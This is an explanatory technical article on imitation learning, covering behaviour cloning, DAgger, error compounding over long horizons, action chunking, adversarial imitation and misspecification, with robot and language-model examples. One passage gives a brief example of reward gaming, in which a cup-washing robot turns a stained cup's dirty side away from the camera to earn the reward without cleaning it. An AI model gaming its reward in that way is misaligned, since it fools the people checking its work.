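# Imitation learning from a supervisor's demonstrations and its limits for finding new sources of reward

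## Learning by copying a supervisor

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of a supervisor performing it. The supervisor may be a person who steers a robot arm by remote control, a person who writes model answers for a chatbot, or another program. Training pushes the system's behaviour towards these examples, and the system gets no score for how well it does. What it can learn to do therefore depends on what the examples contain and whether it can reproduce them.

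### Terms and notation

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, uses the example of a robot that must find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The program that controls the robot is the *agent*. A person who guides the arm through the job is the *supervisor* (many papers say expert, demonstrator or teacher). At each step, the agent receives a *situation*, which is the readings from its cameras and joint sensors, and issues an *action*, such as closing the gripper a little further. A *demonstration* is the record of one attempt by the supervisor, stored as an alternating sequence of situations and actions. The number of steps in an attempt is the *horizon*, $H$. If the robot issues ten actions a second and needs two minutes for a cup, the horizon is 1,200.

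A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The supervisor has one too, in that we could infer it from a long enough record of her habits, even if she could never write it down. The agent's *policy class* is the set of all policies it can represent. The size of its neural network, its sensors and its body all limit this set. For example, a gripper with two fingers cannot copy a supervisor who shifts a cup onto her ring finger.

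*Reward* is a number that measures how good an outcome is, for instance 1 for a clean cup in the right place and 0 for anything else. Gao and colleagues point out that the robot can complete every motion successfully and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs a separate test. In pure imitation, the agent never receives the reward, but people use it to judge the result.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a theoretical study of how imitation depends on the length of the task, put these ideas into symbols. A policy $\pi$ assigns to the situation $x_h$ at step $h$ a probability distribution over actions $a_h$. The policy class is $\Pi$, and the supervisor's policy is $\pi^\star$. If each step carries a reward $r_h$, the expected reward of a policy is

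$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big],$$

where the average runs over the chance in the policy and the chance in the world. Training takes $n$ demonstrations and picks a policy $\hat\pi$ from $\Pi$. The aim is to make the shortfall $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$ small. This is an odd sort of target, because the rewards that define it appear nowhere in the data. If the supervisor succeeds with 97 cups in 100 and the trained robot with 90, the shortfall is 0.07, and the recordings contain neither figure as a training signal.

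The star in $\pi^\star$ can mislead, because in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward) $\pi^\star$ normally stands for the best possible policy, as it does in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026). Foster and colleagues instead use it for whatever the supervisor does, good or bad. They also mostly assume that $\pi^\star$ belongs to $\Pi$, which means that some setting of the agent's network would reproduce the supervisor exactly. When no such setting exists, theorists call this *misspecification*.

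### Three ways to use a supervisor

Suppose the supervisor is better at the task than the agent. There are three basic ways to turn that advantage into training.

A supervisor can teach a robot to wash cups by scoring its attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Or she can wash some cups herself and have the robot learn to do the same. The simplest way to do this is *behaviour cloning*, which uses recordings of her washing to train the robot to predict what she would do in each situation. The remaining option is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from her behaviour what she was trying to achieve, writes that down as a reward, and trains the robot to maximise it.

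Gammelli and colleagues use the example of a car that has to cross a city quickly to distinguish copying an expert from inferring the expert's reward. A system that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular junction because the expert did, and may fail at a junction the expert never visited. A system that infers the reward may learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can apply that preference to streets outside the demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), the standard older survey, counts both methods as imitation learning. The limits of copying concern the narrower sense of the term, which covers only the direct reproduction of behaviour.

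Each method requires something different of the supervisor. To judge the agent's attempts, she must be able to tell good ones from bad, including attempts quite unlike her own. For the agent to copy her, she must be able to do the job in a way that the agent can manage. Inferring the reward also requires a demonstration, and then a guess at its purpose, which is risky because many different rewards fit the same behaviour. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, rightly says that imitation can teach whatever people can demonstrate, but not what they can only judge. Its further claim that an imitator can at best equal its demonstrator is too strong, since some do surpass their teachers, but it describes the usual case fairly well.

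### Why people choose to copy

Copying is attractive first because nobody has to write down a reward. Foster and colleagues observe that in many domains, such as robotic grasping, showing the desired behaviour is simple, while designing a reward to produce it can be hard. Most people can pick up a wet cup with about the right force but couldn't state that force in newtons. Gammelli and colleagues warn that written rewards are also prone to exploitation. If a robot's reward depends on a camera that detects stains, the robot can get the same reward by turning the stained side to the wall as by scrubbing.

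Copying also lets the agent avoid trial and error. Reinforcement learning has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are still unknown, and a robot learning this way in a kitchen may break cups. Gao and colleagues note that a failed attempt may also leave the robot somewhere its plan cannot continue from, and then a person has to step in. Behaviour cloning needs only a fixed set of recordings. It turns the task into supervised learning, the same type of problem as labelling photographs, for which engineers have decades of tools. Foster and colleagues say that in practice it needs less data than reinforcement learning and that training is often much more stable.

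Sometimes the supervisor is a machine that chooses good actions but is slow. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives the example of model predictive control, a method that solves an optimisation problem every time it chooses an action. Engineers run the controller offline, record its actions, and train a network to imitate them. The network is often much faster than the original controller, and takes the same time to choose each action.

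These advantages depend on the circumstances. Gammelli and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be the better choice when a good simulator makes practice easy and harmless. An imitator may also perform poorly if its supervisor is unskilled or inconsistent.

### ALVINN

A widely cited early example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Osa and colleagues list it among the first successes of imitation learning and cite a 1988 paper. That date is slightly off, because the network described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) learned from simulated road images, without a human driver to copy. It drove at 3.5 miles per hour along a 400-metre path through the campus woods.

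Around 1990, Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a van by copying a human driver, using a technique that *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* calls training "on-the-fly". A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes. The network took the camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, as its situation and the driver's current steering direction as the action to predict. It had 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs that ranged from sharp left to sharp right. Its policy class was the set of all functions that a network of this shape can compute. After training, the van drove itself for stretches of up to half a mile at up to 20 miles per hour, the fastest its drive system allowed. The network could process 25 images a second, so half a mile at full speed amounts to a horizon of about 2,250 steering decisions.

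Pomerleau met two difficulties that persist in imitation learning. The first was that the driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings never showed a van that had drifted towards the edge, or how to bring it back. Pomerleau used software to shift and rotate every image into 14 extra views, each with a suitably altered steering direction. How small errors carry an imitator into unrecorded situations has since become a large research subject. The second difficulty arose on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, because the driver's actions were consistent with the ditch's position even though they didn't depend on it. The network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on the left.

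### Copying in 2026

Robots still learn by copying demonstrations, now from far more data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works on networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into motor commands, along with their precursors and relatives. RT-1, a precursor from December 2022, trained on about 130,000 recorded episodes. LingBot-VLA, from January 2026, used about 20,000 hours of teleoperation, in which people steer the robots by remote control, and its developers saw steady gains as they increased the data from 3,000 hours. Supervised training on demonstrations from a particular robot is still the default way to adapt such a model to that robot. Kadam and Parsa add that reinforcement learning from deployment has recently become practical at scale.

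Language models also learn by copying, in a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the horizon is the length of the answer. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of an example answer. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this as a standard instance of behaviour cloning. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) gives the same objective for robots, which is to maximise the logarithm of the probability of the recorded actions.

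*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses 9.01 million examples for its supervised stage, which it describes as the stage that "sets the floor RL builds on". Similarly, *ZGCM-1* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning to establish how the model responds, and reinforcement learning then improves its mathematics and code. Supervised training can also follow reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) identified the weaknesses that remained after reinforcement learning and targeted them with another supervised round, which used about 330 billion tokens for its 375-billion-parameter model.

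### Reward that nobody demonstrated

Suppose the reward in the kitchen example is the number of clean cups per hour. In every demonstration, the supervisor washes the cups one at a time. The robot's arm could fill the sink and soak a dozen together, which would triple the count, but no recording shows even the first step of that method.

This is *undemonstrated reward*: high reward that is reached only by behaviour absent from the demonstrations. To make the idea exact, call an action demonstrated in a situation if the supervisor's policy has some chance of arriving in that situation and taking that action there. Let $J_{\text{dem}}$ be the highest expected reward of any policy that confines itself to demonstrated actions. Undemonstrated reward exists for an agent with policy class $\Pi$ when

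$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) > J_{\text{dem}},$$

and the difference between the two sides says how much of it there is.

The supervisor's own policy takes only demonstrated actions, so $J_{\text{dem}}$ is at least $J(\pi^\star)$ and may well be higher. For example, if a supervisor rinses sometimes with hot water and sometimes with cold, an agent that always used hot water might earn more reward than she does without taking any undemonstrated action. Such an improvement does not exceed $J_{\text{dem}}$, so it does not count as undemonstrated reward, but it helps explain how a copier can occasionally outperform its teacher.

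In practice, "some chance" is too generous a standard for calling a behaviour demonstrated. A language model that serves as supervisor typically gives every possible token some probability, so by this standard it demonstrates everything. A more sensible standard is that the behaviour is likely to appear in the data that the agent actually gets. If the supervisor uses a trick in a fraction $p$ of her attempts, $n$ independent demonstrations all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Several of the robot systems that Kadam and Parsa list have 50 demonstrations per task. A set of that size has about a 60 per cent chance of missing a trick that the supervisor uses once in a hundred attempts. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes a related distinction for the learner with the term "effective support", which is roughly the behaviour that a model can be relied on to produce, as against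 what it might conceivably produce.

Copying can fall short of the best achievable reward for two separate reasons. First, the supervisor may demonstrate behavior that the agent cannot reproduce, as when a deft person stacks blocks quickly and a clumsier robot, copying the speed, knocks the tower over. More recordings of the same person do not remove this mismatch between $\pi^\star$ and $\Pi$. Second, even an agent that can match the supervisor perfectly and has unlimited recordings only reaches $J(\pi^\star)$, because nothing in its training leads it to behavior the supervisor does not show. An objective that scores only agreement with the recordings gives the same score to any action that nobody took, whether it is excellent or disastrous.

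## Matching the supervisor's actions, and how errors grow

Behaviour cloning treats every step of every demonstration as a separate training example. The cup-washing robot needs 1,200 actions for a cup, so 50 demonstrations give 60,000 examples. Training then looks for the policy in the class $\Pi$ that makes the recorded actions most probable. Foster and colleagues write this as

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i\mid x_h^i)},$$

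where $x_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are the situation and the action at step $h$ of demonstration $i$. Each term in the sum is the *log loss* of one example. A policy that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and at zero it is infinite, so the fitted policy cannot rule out anything that the supervisor did.

If the policy is a neural network, an optimiser lowers the sum by adjusting the network's weights a little at a time. Engineers usually hold back some recordings to check that the network can predict actions in data it was not trained on. After training, the weights stay fixed. The robot repeatedly reads its cameras, draws an action from $\hat\pi$ and carries it out until the attempt ends.

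The policy with the lowest log loss also makes the complete demonstrations most probable. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, point out that the probability of a complete demonstration is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the probabilities of the world's responses. The probabilities of the responses are the same for every policy, so the agent needs no model of how cups slide or water runs. Cao and Xie also note that pretraining language models on existing text is behaviour cloning.

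### How one error leads to the next

Guarantees for supervised learning normally assume that the examples in use come from the same source as those in training. This holds for a program that labels photographs, because a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph. Ross and Bagnell (2010) observed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the assumption fails for imitation, where each action influences the situations that follow. If the robot tilts a cup slightly too far, the cup slips in the gripper, and the camera shows it at an angle that appears in no recording. The network still outputs an action, but its behavior at that angle was never checked in training. Another error becomes more likely, and it may take the robot further from anything the supervisor showed.

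Suppose the robot picks a wrong action 1 per cent of the time in situations like the recorded ones, and the task takes 100 steps. The chance of a run without any error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. What happens in the other runs depends on whether the robot can recover. If it never does, the expected number of steps spent off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^{t}\big)\approx 37.$$

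If a robot has a 1 per cent chance of error at each of 100 steps and recovers from every error at once, each error affects only one step, and the expected number of wrong steps is $100\times 0.01=1$. A robot that doesn't recover would have the same 1 per cent error rate on held-back recordings, so we can't use that test to tell the two apart.

If the robot never recovers from an error, the time it spends off course at first grows faster than the length of the task. It spends about 0.53 steps off course on average in a 10-step task and about 1.97 in a 20-step task, nearly four times as many. As long as errors are rare over the whole run, the average is roughly $\epsilon H^2/2$ for an error rate of $\epsilon$ and a task of $H$ steps. On long tasks the growth slows, because the robot cannot be off course for more steps than the task has.

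### The squared bound and DAgger

Ross and Bagnell turned this pattern into a theorem. Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability that the agent's action differs from the supervisor's, measured in situations that the supervisor visits, and let each step carry a reward between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le \epsilon H^2.$$

Over $H$ steps, the expected number of differences between the agent's actions and the supervisor's is $\epsilon H$, so the probability of at least one difference is at most $\epsilon H$. Until the first difference, the agent is exactly where the supervisor would be. After it, the agent can lose at most $H$, the reward of the whole attempt. The expected loss is therefore at most $\epsilon H^2$.

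The bound is pessimistic. In the example above, it allows a loss of 100 steps out of 100, while even the robot that never recovers loses only 37. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the bound can't be improved for all tasks, because on some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the horizon. The cup robot would need an error rate below one in 1.4 million for the bound to guarantee that it loses no more than one step's reward in 1,200.

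An early remedy trained a separate policy for every step, each on the situations that the previous policies actually led to. This is impractical when $H$ is large. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which keeps a single policy and changes the data:

1. The supervisor gives demonstrations, and the agent trains on them as usual.
2. The agent attempts the task itself. For every situation it reaches, the supervisor says what she would have done there.
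3. These new examples join the old ones, the agent trains again on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

After several rounds, the collection covers the situations that the agent's own mistakes produce. The supervisor may also control some of the steps in early rounds, because a poor first policy can reach situations that a better one never would. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the supervisor has control only in the first round, often worked best. They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human supervisor and on *Super Mario Bros.* with a planning program as supervisor, and it did better than earlier methods on both.

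How much DAgger helps depends on how forgiving the task is. Let $Q^{\pi^\star}(x,a)$ be the reward still to come if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$ and the supervisor then takes over. Foster and colleagues define the *recoverability parameter* as

$$\mu=\max_{x,a}\big(Q^{\pi^\star}(x,\pi^\star(x))-Q^{\pi^\star}(x,a)\big)_+ ,$$

where the maximum also runs over the steps of the task. This is the most that one wrong action can cost when an expert is there to clear up after it. DAgger's shortfall is at most about $\mu H\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ now measured in the situations that the agent itself reaches. If the supervisor can right a tilted cup in two steps, $\mu$ is about 2 and the loss grows only in proportion to $H$. If the cup shatters and ends the attempt, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain cloning.

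DAgger also requires more from the supervisor, who has to stay available throughout training and name the right action in situations she isn't controlling. This is awkward for a person watching a robot arm move. It is much easier for a language model, and on-policy distillation, discussed later, relies on this.

### When the squared growth disappears

For more than a decade, theorists took the squared bound as evidence that copying from fixed recordings is fundamentally harder than copying with the supervisor on call. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that this is often wrong. Under their assumptions, ordinary behaviour cloning with the log loss satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

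$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the most reward that one attempt can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The horizon does not appear. With a class of 1,000 policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95 per cent confidence, the shortfall is at most 8.5 per cent of $R$, whether an attempt takes 100 steps or 10,000.

The result assumes that the supervisor is deterministic, meaning that she always does the same thing in the same situation, and that her policy belongs to $\Pi$, an assumption that the next section drops. It also assumes that the size of the class does not grow with the horizon, which is reasonable when one network with one set of weights chooses the action at every step. Theorists call this *parameter sharing*, and nearly all practical systems have it. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ is itself proportional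 to $H$, which brings back a factor of $H$. The horizon can also enter through $R$. A robot that earns 1 for a clean cup has $R=1$ however long it takes, but if every step can earn up to 1, then $R=H$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon, which is still much better than growing with its square.

The proof looks at whole runs instead of single steps. On the same task, the supervisor and the agent produce the same run until the first step at which they would choose differently, so the probability that they differ somewhere is the same whichever of them is in control. Recordings of the supervisor can therefore be used to measure how often the agent will differ from the supervisor when it acts alone. A difference lowers a run's reward by at most $R$, and training with the log loss keeps such runs rare because it fits complete demonstrations.

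This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's. They took the error rate $\epsilon$ as given and analysed its effect over $H$ steps, whereas Foster and colleagues took the number of demonstrations as given. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, and under parameter sharing every example trains the same weights, so the error rate need not stay at 1 per cent as the task gets longer. If errors are spread evenly across the steps, the new bound requires $\epsilon$ to shrink roughly as $1/H$.

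Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with supervisors that were trained networks, and gave each imitator the same architecture as its supervisor so an exact copy was possible. The shortfall did not grow with the horizon for a simulated stick figure learning to walk or for the Atari game *BeamRider*, but it did in a language task where the agent had to close strings of brackets in the right order. Longer strings required a more complex network to represent the supervisor, so the assumption of a fixed class no longer held.

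If the agent uses parameter sharing and can represent the supervisor's policy, no method that queries the supervisor during training, including DAgger, can beat log-loss cloning on every class of policies, even when mistakes are easy to repair. DAgger can still do better in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the supervisor's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the correction at the second step is simple. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction from a few attempts.

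The assumption that supervisors are deterministic is the most doubtful one for humans, since a person who washes the same cup twice will not move in exactly the same way. When the supervisor's actions vary and there are rewards at every step, the shortfall is of order $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, so the number of demonstrations needed to reach a fixed shortfall again grows with $H^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can question the supervisor. The number grows linearly with $H$ if no single action, good or bad, changes the later reward by much.

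### Continuous actions

The bounds so far treat each action as either right or wrong. This suits tokens and game buttons, but a motor command is a real number, and a network almost never reproduces the recorded value exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner gets arbitrarily close to the supervisor's actions with enough data but matches them exactly with probability zero. Results that rely on exact matches provide no guarantee for such a learner.

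With continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially even when the supervisor is smooth and deterministic and the system is *stable*. Stable means that the effect of any small push dies away exponentially, whether the supervisor is in control or nobody is. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks of this kind, lasting $H$ steps, on which every smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in use at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the error achievable on the supervisor's data, until the error reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The result also holds if the imitator adds random noise that does not depend on the situation, and it holds for any training method that learns only from the recordings.

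The construction uses two possible worlds. The supervisor moves only up and down, and in the same way in both, so the agent cannot tell from the demonstrations which world it is in. Suppose the agent copies her but also makes a small sideways error. The demonstrations do not show how she would respond, so let the agent correct the error in proportion to its size, with strength $k$. For one choice of the constants in the construction, each step multiplies the sideways error by $1.4+k$ in one world and by $-0.9+k$ in the other. An error shrinks only if its multiplier lies between $-1$ and $1$. The two multipliers are 2.3 apart, so no value of $k$ shrinks the error in both worlds, and the best compromise ($k=-0.25$) still lets errors grow by 15 per cent a step. An agent that did nothing would be safe in either world. Copying the up-and-down movement cancels a coupling between the two directions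 that would have damped the sideways error in the first world.

In simulations of such a system, the imitator's error on recordings held back from training fell as training went on, but its error in use rose. Purely random actions ended up doing better than every learned policy.

The problem is worse when the system is unstable on its own, like a pole balanced on a fingertip. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that error then grows on the order of $2^H$, again up to a ceiling, for any algorithm that has only the supervisor's recordings. In this case, giving the policy memory or using randomness cleverly does not prevent the growth.

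These are worst cases, and engineers often avoid real-valued outputs by rounding each motor command to one of a finite set of tokens, as many vision-language-action models do. The rounding creates an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. Cao and Xie prove that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the token probabilities change little between neighbouring situations. Bins of equal width meet the second condition more easily than learned tokens, which can fit the recordings closely but still jump from one token to another after a tiny change in the situation.

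### Changing the data or the timing

One way to avoid exponential error growth is to make the demonstrations less perfect. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids it when the recordings spread widely enough around the supervisor's usual path and she reliably corrects deviations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to collect such data. In some demonstrations, a computer adds small random disturbances to the supervisor's commands before the robot carries them out. The recording keeps the commands she intended, so the training data include her corrections when the robot is knocked slightly off course. The other demonstrations are left undisturbed, because a policy trained only on disturbed runs can settle on a slightly shifted path. Pomerleau's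 shifted road images served the same purpose in ALVINN, though his software had to calculate the corrections.

Unlike DAgger, this method collects data once, before training. Zhang and colleagues found that, with enough noise, it worked about as well in a simulated running task as methods that return to the supervisor repeatedly. The method also works for systems that are unstable on their own, because it changes the data that the $2^H$ result depends on.

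The more common practice in robotics is *action chunking*. The agent predicts the next several actions at once, say 10, and carries them all out before looking at its cameras again and predicting the next 10. This helps control errors because the agent cannot react to its own errors during a chunk, and those reactions caused the damage in the construction with two worlds. In a stable system, the errors fade while the chunk runs. Zhang and colleagues prove that in such a system, moderately long chunks keep the total error in use within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, and that this multiple does not depend on the horizon. The guarantee does not hold if the agent predicts 10 actions but carries out only one before looking again.

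Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the network only chooses target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand to them. Without such a controller, chunking may fail.

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that this theory explains only part of chunking's success in practice. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with a *delayed policy*, which makes a fresh decision at every step but bases it on an old camera image. The delayed policy did as well as chunking or better on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so the usual explanation that chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions cannot be right for these tasks. The agent also doesn't need to plan a coordinated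 sequence of actions. The people in the demonstrations seem to act with a lag, since their actions were easiest to predict from the image 10 steps earlier.

In some other settings a fixed delay was not enough. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to "implicit ensembling". A network that predicts 10 actions has learned to choose an action from the current image or from any one of the nine before it. It therefore contains 10 slightly different policies, and mixing them makes behaviour more robust. When the researchers ran a chunking network one step at a time with a randomly chosen delay, it matched chunking in all their simulated and real tests.

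Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, instead varied the supervisor. In one simulated task, a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. A scripted supervisor chose its actions from the latest two images, which were also all that the agent saw. Agents trained on 200 or more of its demonstrations did best when they looked again after every action. When the researchers gave the script some human habits, such as pauses of hidden length and repeated attempts to line up the leg, the agents did better with longer chunks, as they did with human demonstrations. An agent that sees only two images cannot tell how long it has been pausing and may wait forever, but a long chunk carries it past the pause.

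Compounding errors still mattered when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations, even agents that copied the simple script did best with chunks of four actions. But three rounds of a DAgger variant, in which a person supplied corrections from the point where an attempt went wrong, hardly changed the best chunk length. A longer memory did change it. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with human habits, agents that saw 12 to 20 images and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2 per cent success, against 90.6 per cent for the best agent with two images. Zeng and colleagues ran these tests on a single simulated task, so compounding errors could matter more in other tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially, but the growth seems to be less severe in ordinary handling tasks with a few hundred demonstrations.

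### Matching whole behaviours with a discriminator

All the methods above train on one action, or one chunk of actions, at a time. Ho and Ermon, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), compare behaviour over entire runs. They use a second network, the *discriminator*, which sees a situation and an action and estimates the probability $D(x,a)$ that the pair came from the agent and not from the supervisor. Apart from a term that encourages the agent to keep its actions varied, the objective is

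$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[\log D(x,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}^{\pi^\star}\big[\log\big(1-D(x,a)\big)\big].$$

The agent attempts the task, and the discriminator trains to distinguish the agent's steps from the supervisor's recorded ones. The agent receives a reward for each of its steps that the discriminator classifies as the supervisor's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a later paper on making the method more efficient, explains that the agent uses reinforcement learning to maximise this reward. The two networks train in turn until, ideally, the discriminator can do no better than chance. At that point the agent visits every situation, and takes every action in it, as often as the supervisor does.

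This rewards the agent for recovering from errors. If a robot lets a cup slip, it ends up in situations that never appear in the recordings. The discriminator easily distinguishes these from the supervisor's, so the reward stays low until the robot returns to situations like those in the recordings. Behaviour cloning has no such signal because it doesn't use data from the agent's own behaviour. The supervisor doesn't have to label anything either. But the agent must practise, so the robot may break cups while it learns.

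The practice does not always help. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the known guarantees. To halve the shortfall, log-loss cloning of a deterministic supervisor needs about twice as many demonstrations and no practice. Earlier adversarial methods with general policy classes need, in the worst case, about four times as many demonstrations and four times as much practice. The paper's own adversarial method, which penalises extreme rewards and large departures from a reference policy, needs only twice as much of each, even when the supervisor is not deterministic. However, its guarantee concerns a modified measure of success that includes those penalties.

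The reward in adversarial imitation is also a substitute for the task's true reward. It measures how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the supervisor's, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* cautions that it might not correspond to the true reward. If a robot found a way to soak a dozen cups at once, it would receive a low reward because the discriminator could easily distinguish this from anything the supervisor had done.

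## When the agent cannot do what the supervisor does

Log-loss cloning has a guarantee that does not worsen with the length of the task, but only if some policy in the agent's class $\Pi$ equals the supervisor's. A robot with two fingers cannot exactly copy a person with five, so it does not meet this condition. It will learn some other behaviour, which depends on how training measures resemblance to the supervisor. That behaviour can be far worse than the best the robot could do.

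### The block-stacking robot

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives an example. A person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95 per cent of her attempts she finishes the stack in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5 per cent the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can easily fail, and its failures look almost exactly like hers.

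Suppose the robot fails with probability $q$ and otherwise stacks slowly. The simplest measure of resemblance is the probability that one attempt by the robot and one by the person have the same outcome. The person fails 5 per cent of the time and never stacks slowly, so the outcomes match only when both fail, which has probability $0.05q$. This is 5 per cent for a robot that always fails and zero for one that always stacks slowly.

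The *total variation distance* adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and halves the sum. For constant failure it is $\tfrac12(0.95+0.95)=0.95$, and for constant slow stacking it is $\tfrac12(0.95+0.05+1)=1$. A perfect observer who sees one attempt and guesses who made it would be right 97.5 per cent of the time in the first case and always in the second.

The *KL divergence* from robot to human is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the robot does something to how often the person does it, averaged over the robot's behaviour. If the robot always fails and the person fails 5% of the time, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.05)=\ln 20\approx 3.0$. If the robot ever stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does.

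| | Always fail | Fail 5%, stack slowly 95% | Always stack slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the same outcome | 5% | 0.25% | 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| KL(robot, human) | ln 20 | infinite | infinite |
| Towers left standing | 0 | 95% | 100% |

By all three measures, a robot that always fails imitates the supervisor better than one that always succeeds. Total variation favours failure least, since it gives the same 0.95 to any robot that fails at least 5 per cent of the time. A discriminator trained with the log loss does distinguish between these robots. If we treat each attempt as a single action, the divergence it estimates is about 0.59 for constant failure, 0.66 for the mixture and 0.69 for constant slow stacking.

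Behaviour cloning does no better. Its log loss is infinite for every policy available to the robot, because 95 of every 100 demonstrations show a quick stack that the robot cannot perform. A real network would give the quick stack some tiny probability, which makes the loss finite. Those 95 demonstrations then add about the same loss whatever else the robot does, so only the five failures make a difference, and the loss is lowest when the robot fails as often as possible.

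The person wants a slow, successful stack, which she never demonstrates. The measures go wrong because they have to allow for any purpose she might have had. In tasks where each situation includes the full history, the total variation distance equals the largest shortfall that any reward between 0 and 1 could produce (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*). The worst reward for the slow stacker gives 1 for a quick stack or a collapse and 0 for a slow stack. The recordings are consistent with this reward, even though nobody would want it.

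An engineer could repair the example by comparing only whether the tower stands. Slow stacking would then be a distance of 0.05 from the person's behaviour, and constant failure would stay at 0.95. But deciding that the tower matters and the time doesn't is already specifying part of a reward, and listing everything that doesn't matter is much harder in a richer task. Christiano concludes that the obvious response is to go back to maximising something, such as a goal inferred from the person's behaviour or a rater's score.

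### Where the mismatch comes from

The robot's problem is a case of misspecification. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, distinguish it from two other reasons an imitator falls short. The optimiser may miss the best policy in the policy class, or there may be too few demonstrations to identify that policy. More computation can help with the first and more demonstrations with the second, but neither removes misspecification, which depends only on the supervisor and the policy class.

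An agent commonly cannot do what its supervisor does because their bodies differ. A humanoid robot cannot reproduce a person's movements exactly because its joints and proportions are different. Even two robots of the same make differ slightly in the lengths of their links, and wear increases the differences, so movements recorded on one may not quite suit the other. Sometimes the supervisor knows something that the agent cannot observe. A language model may also be too small to represent the behaviour of the larger model that supplies its examples.

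### How far training falls short of the best available policy

If an exact copy is impossible, a natural hope is that training will at least find the closest one. Rohatgi and colleagues ask when it does. They measure closeness by the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$, which sums $(\sqrt{P(z)}-\sqrt{Q(z)})^2$ over every possible run $z$. It is 0 for identical behaviour and 2 for behaviour with no overlap. They look for guarantees of the form

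$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^\star)\ \le\ C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(\pi,\pi^\star)+\varepsilon(n),$$

where $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. If $\Pi$ contains the supervisor's policy, the minimum is zero and $C$ doesn't matter. Otherwise $C$ is the factor by which training multiplies the error of the best available policy.

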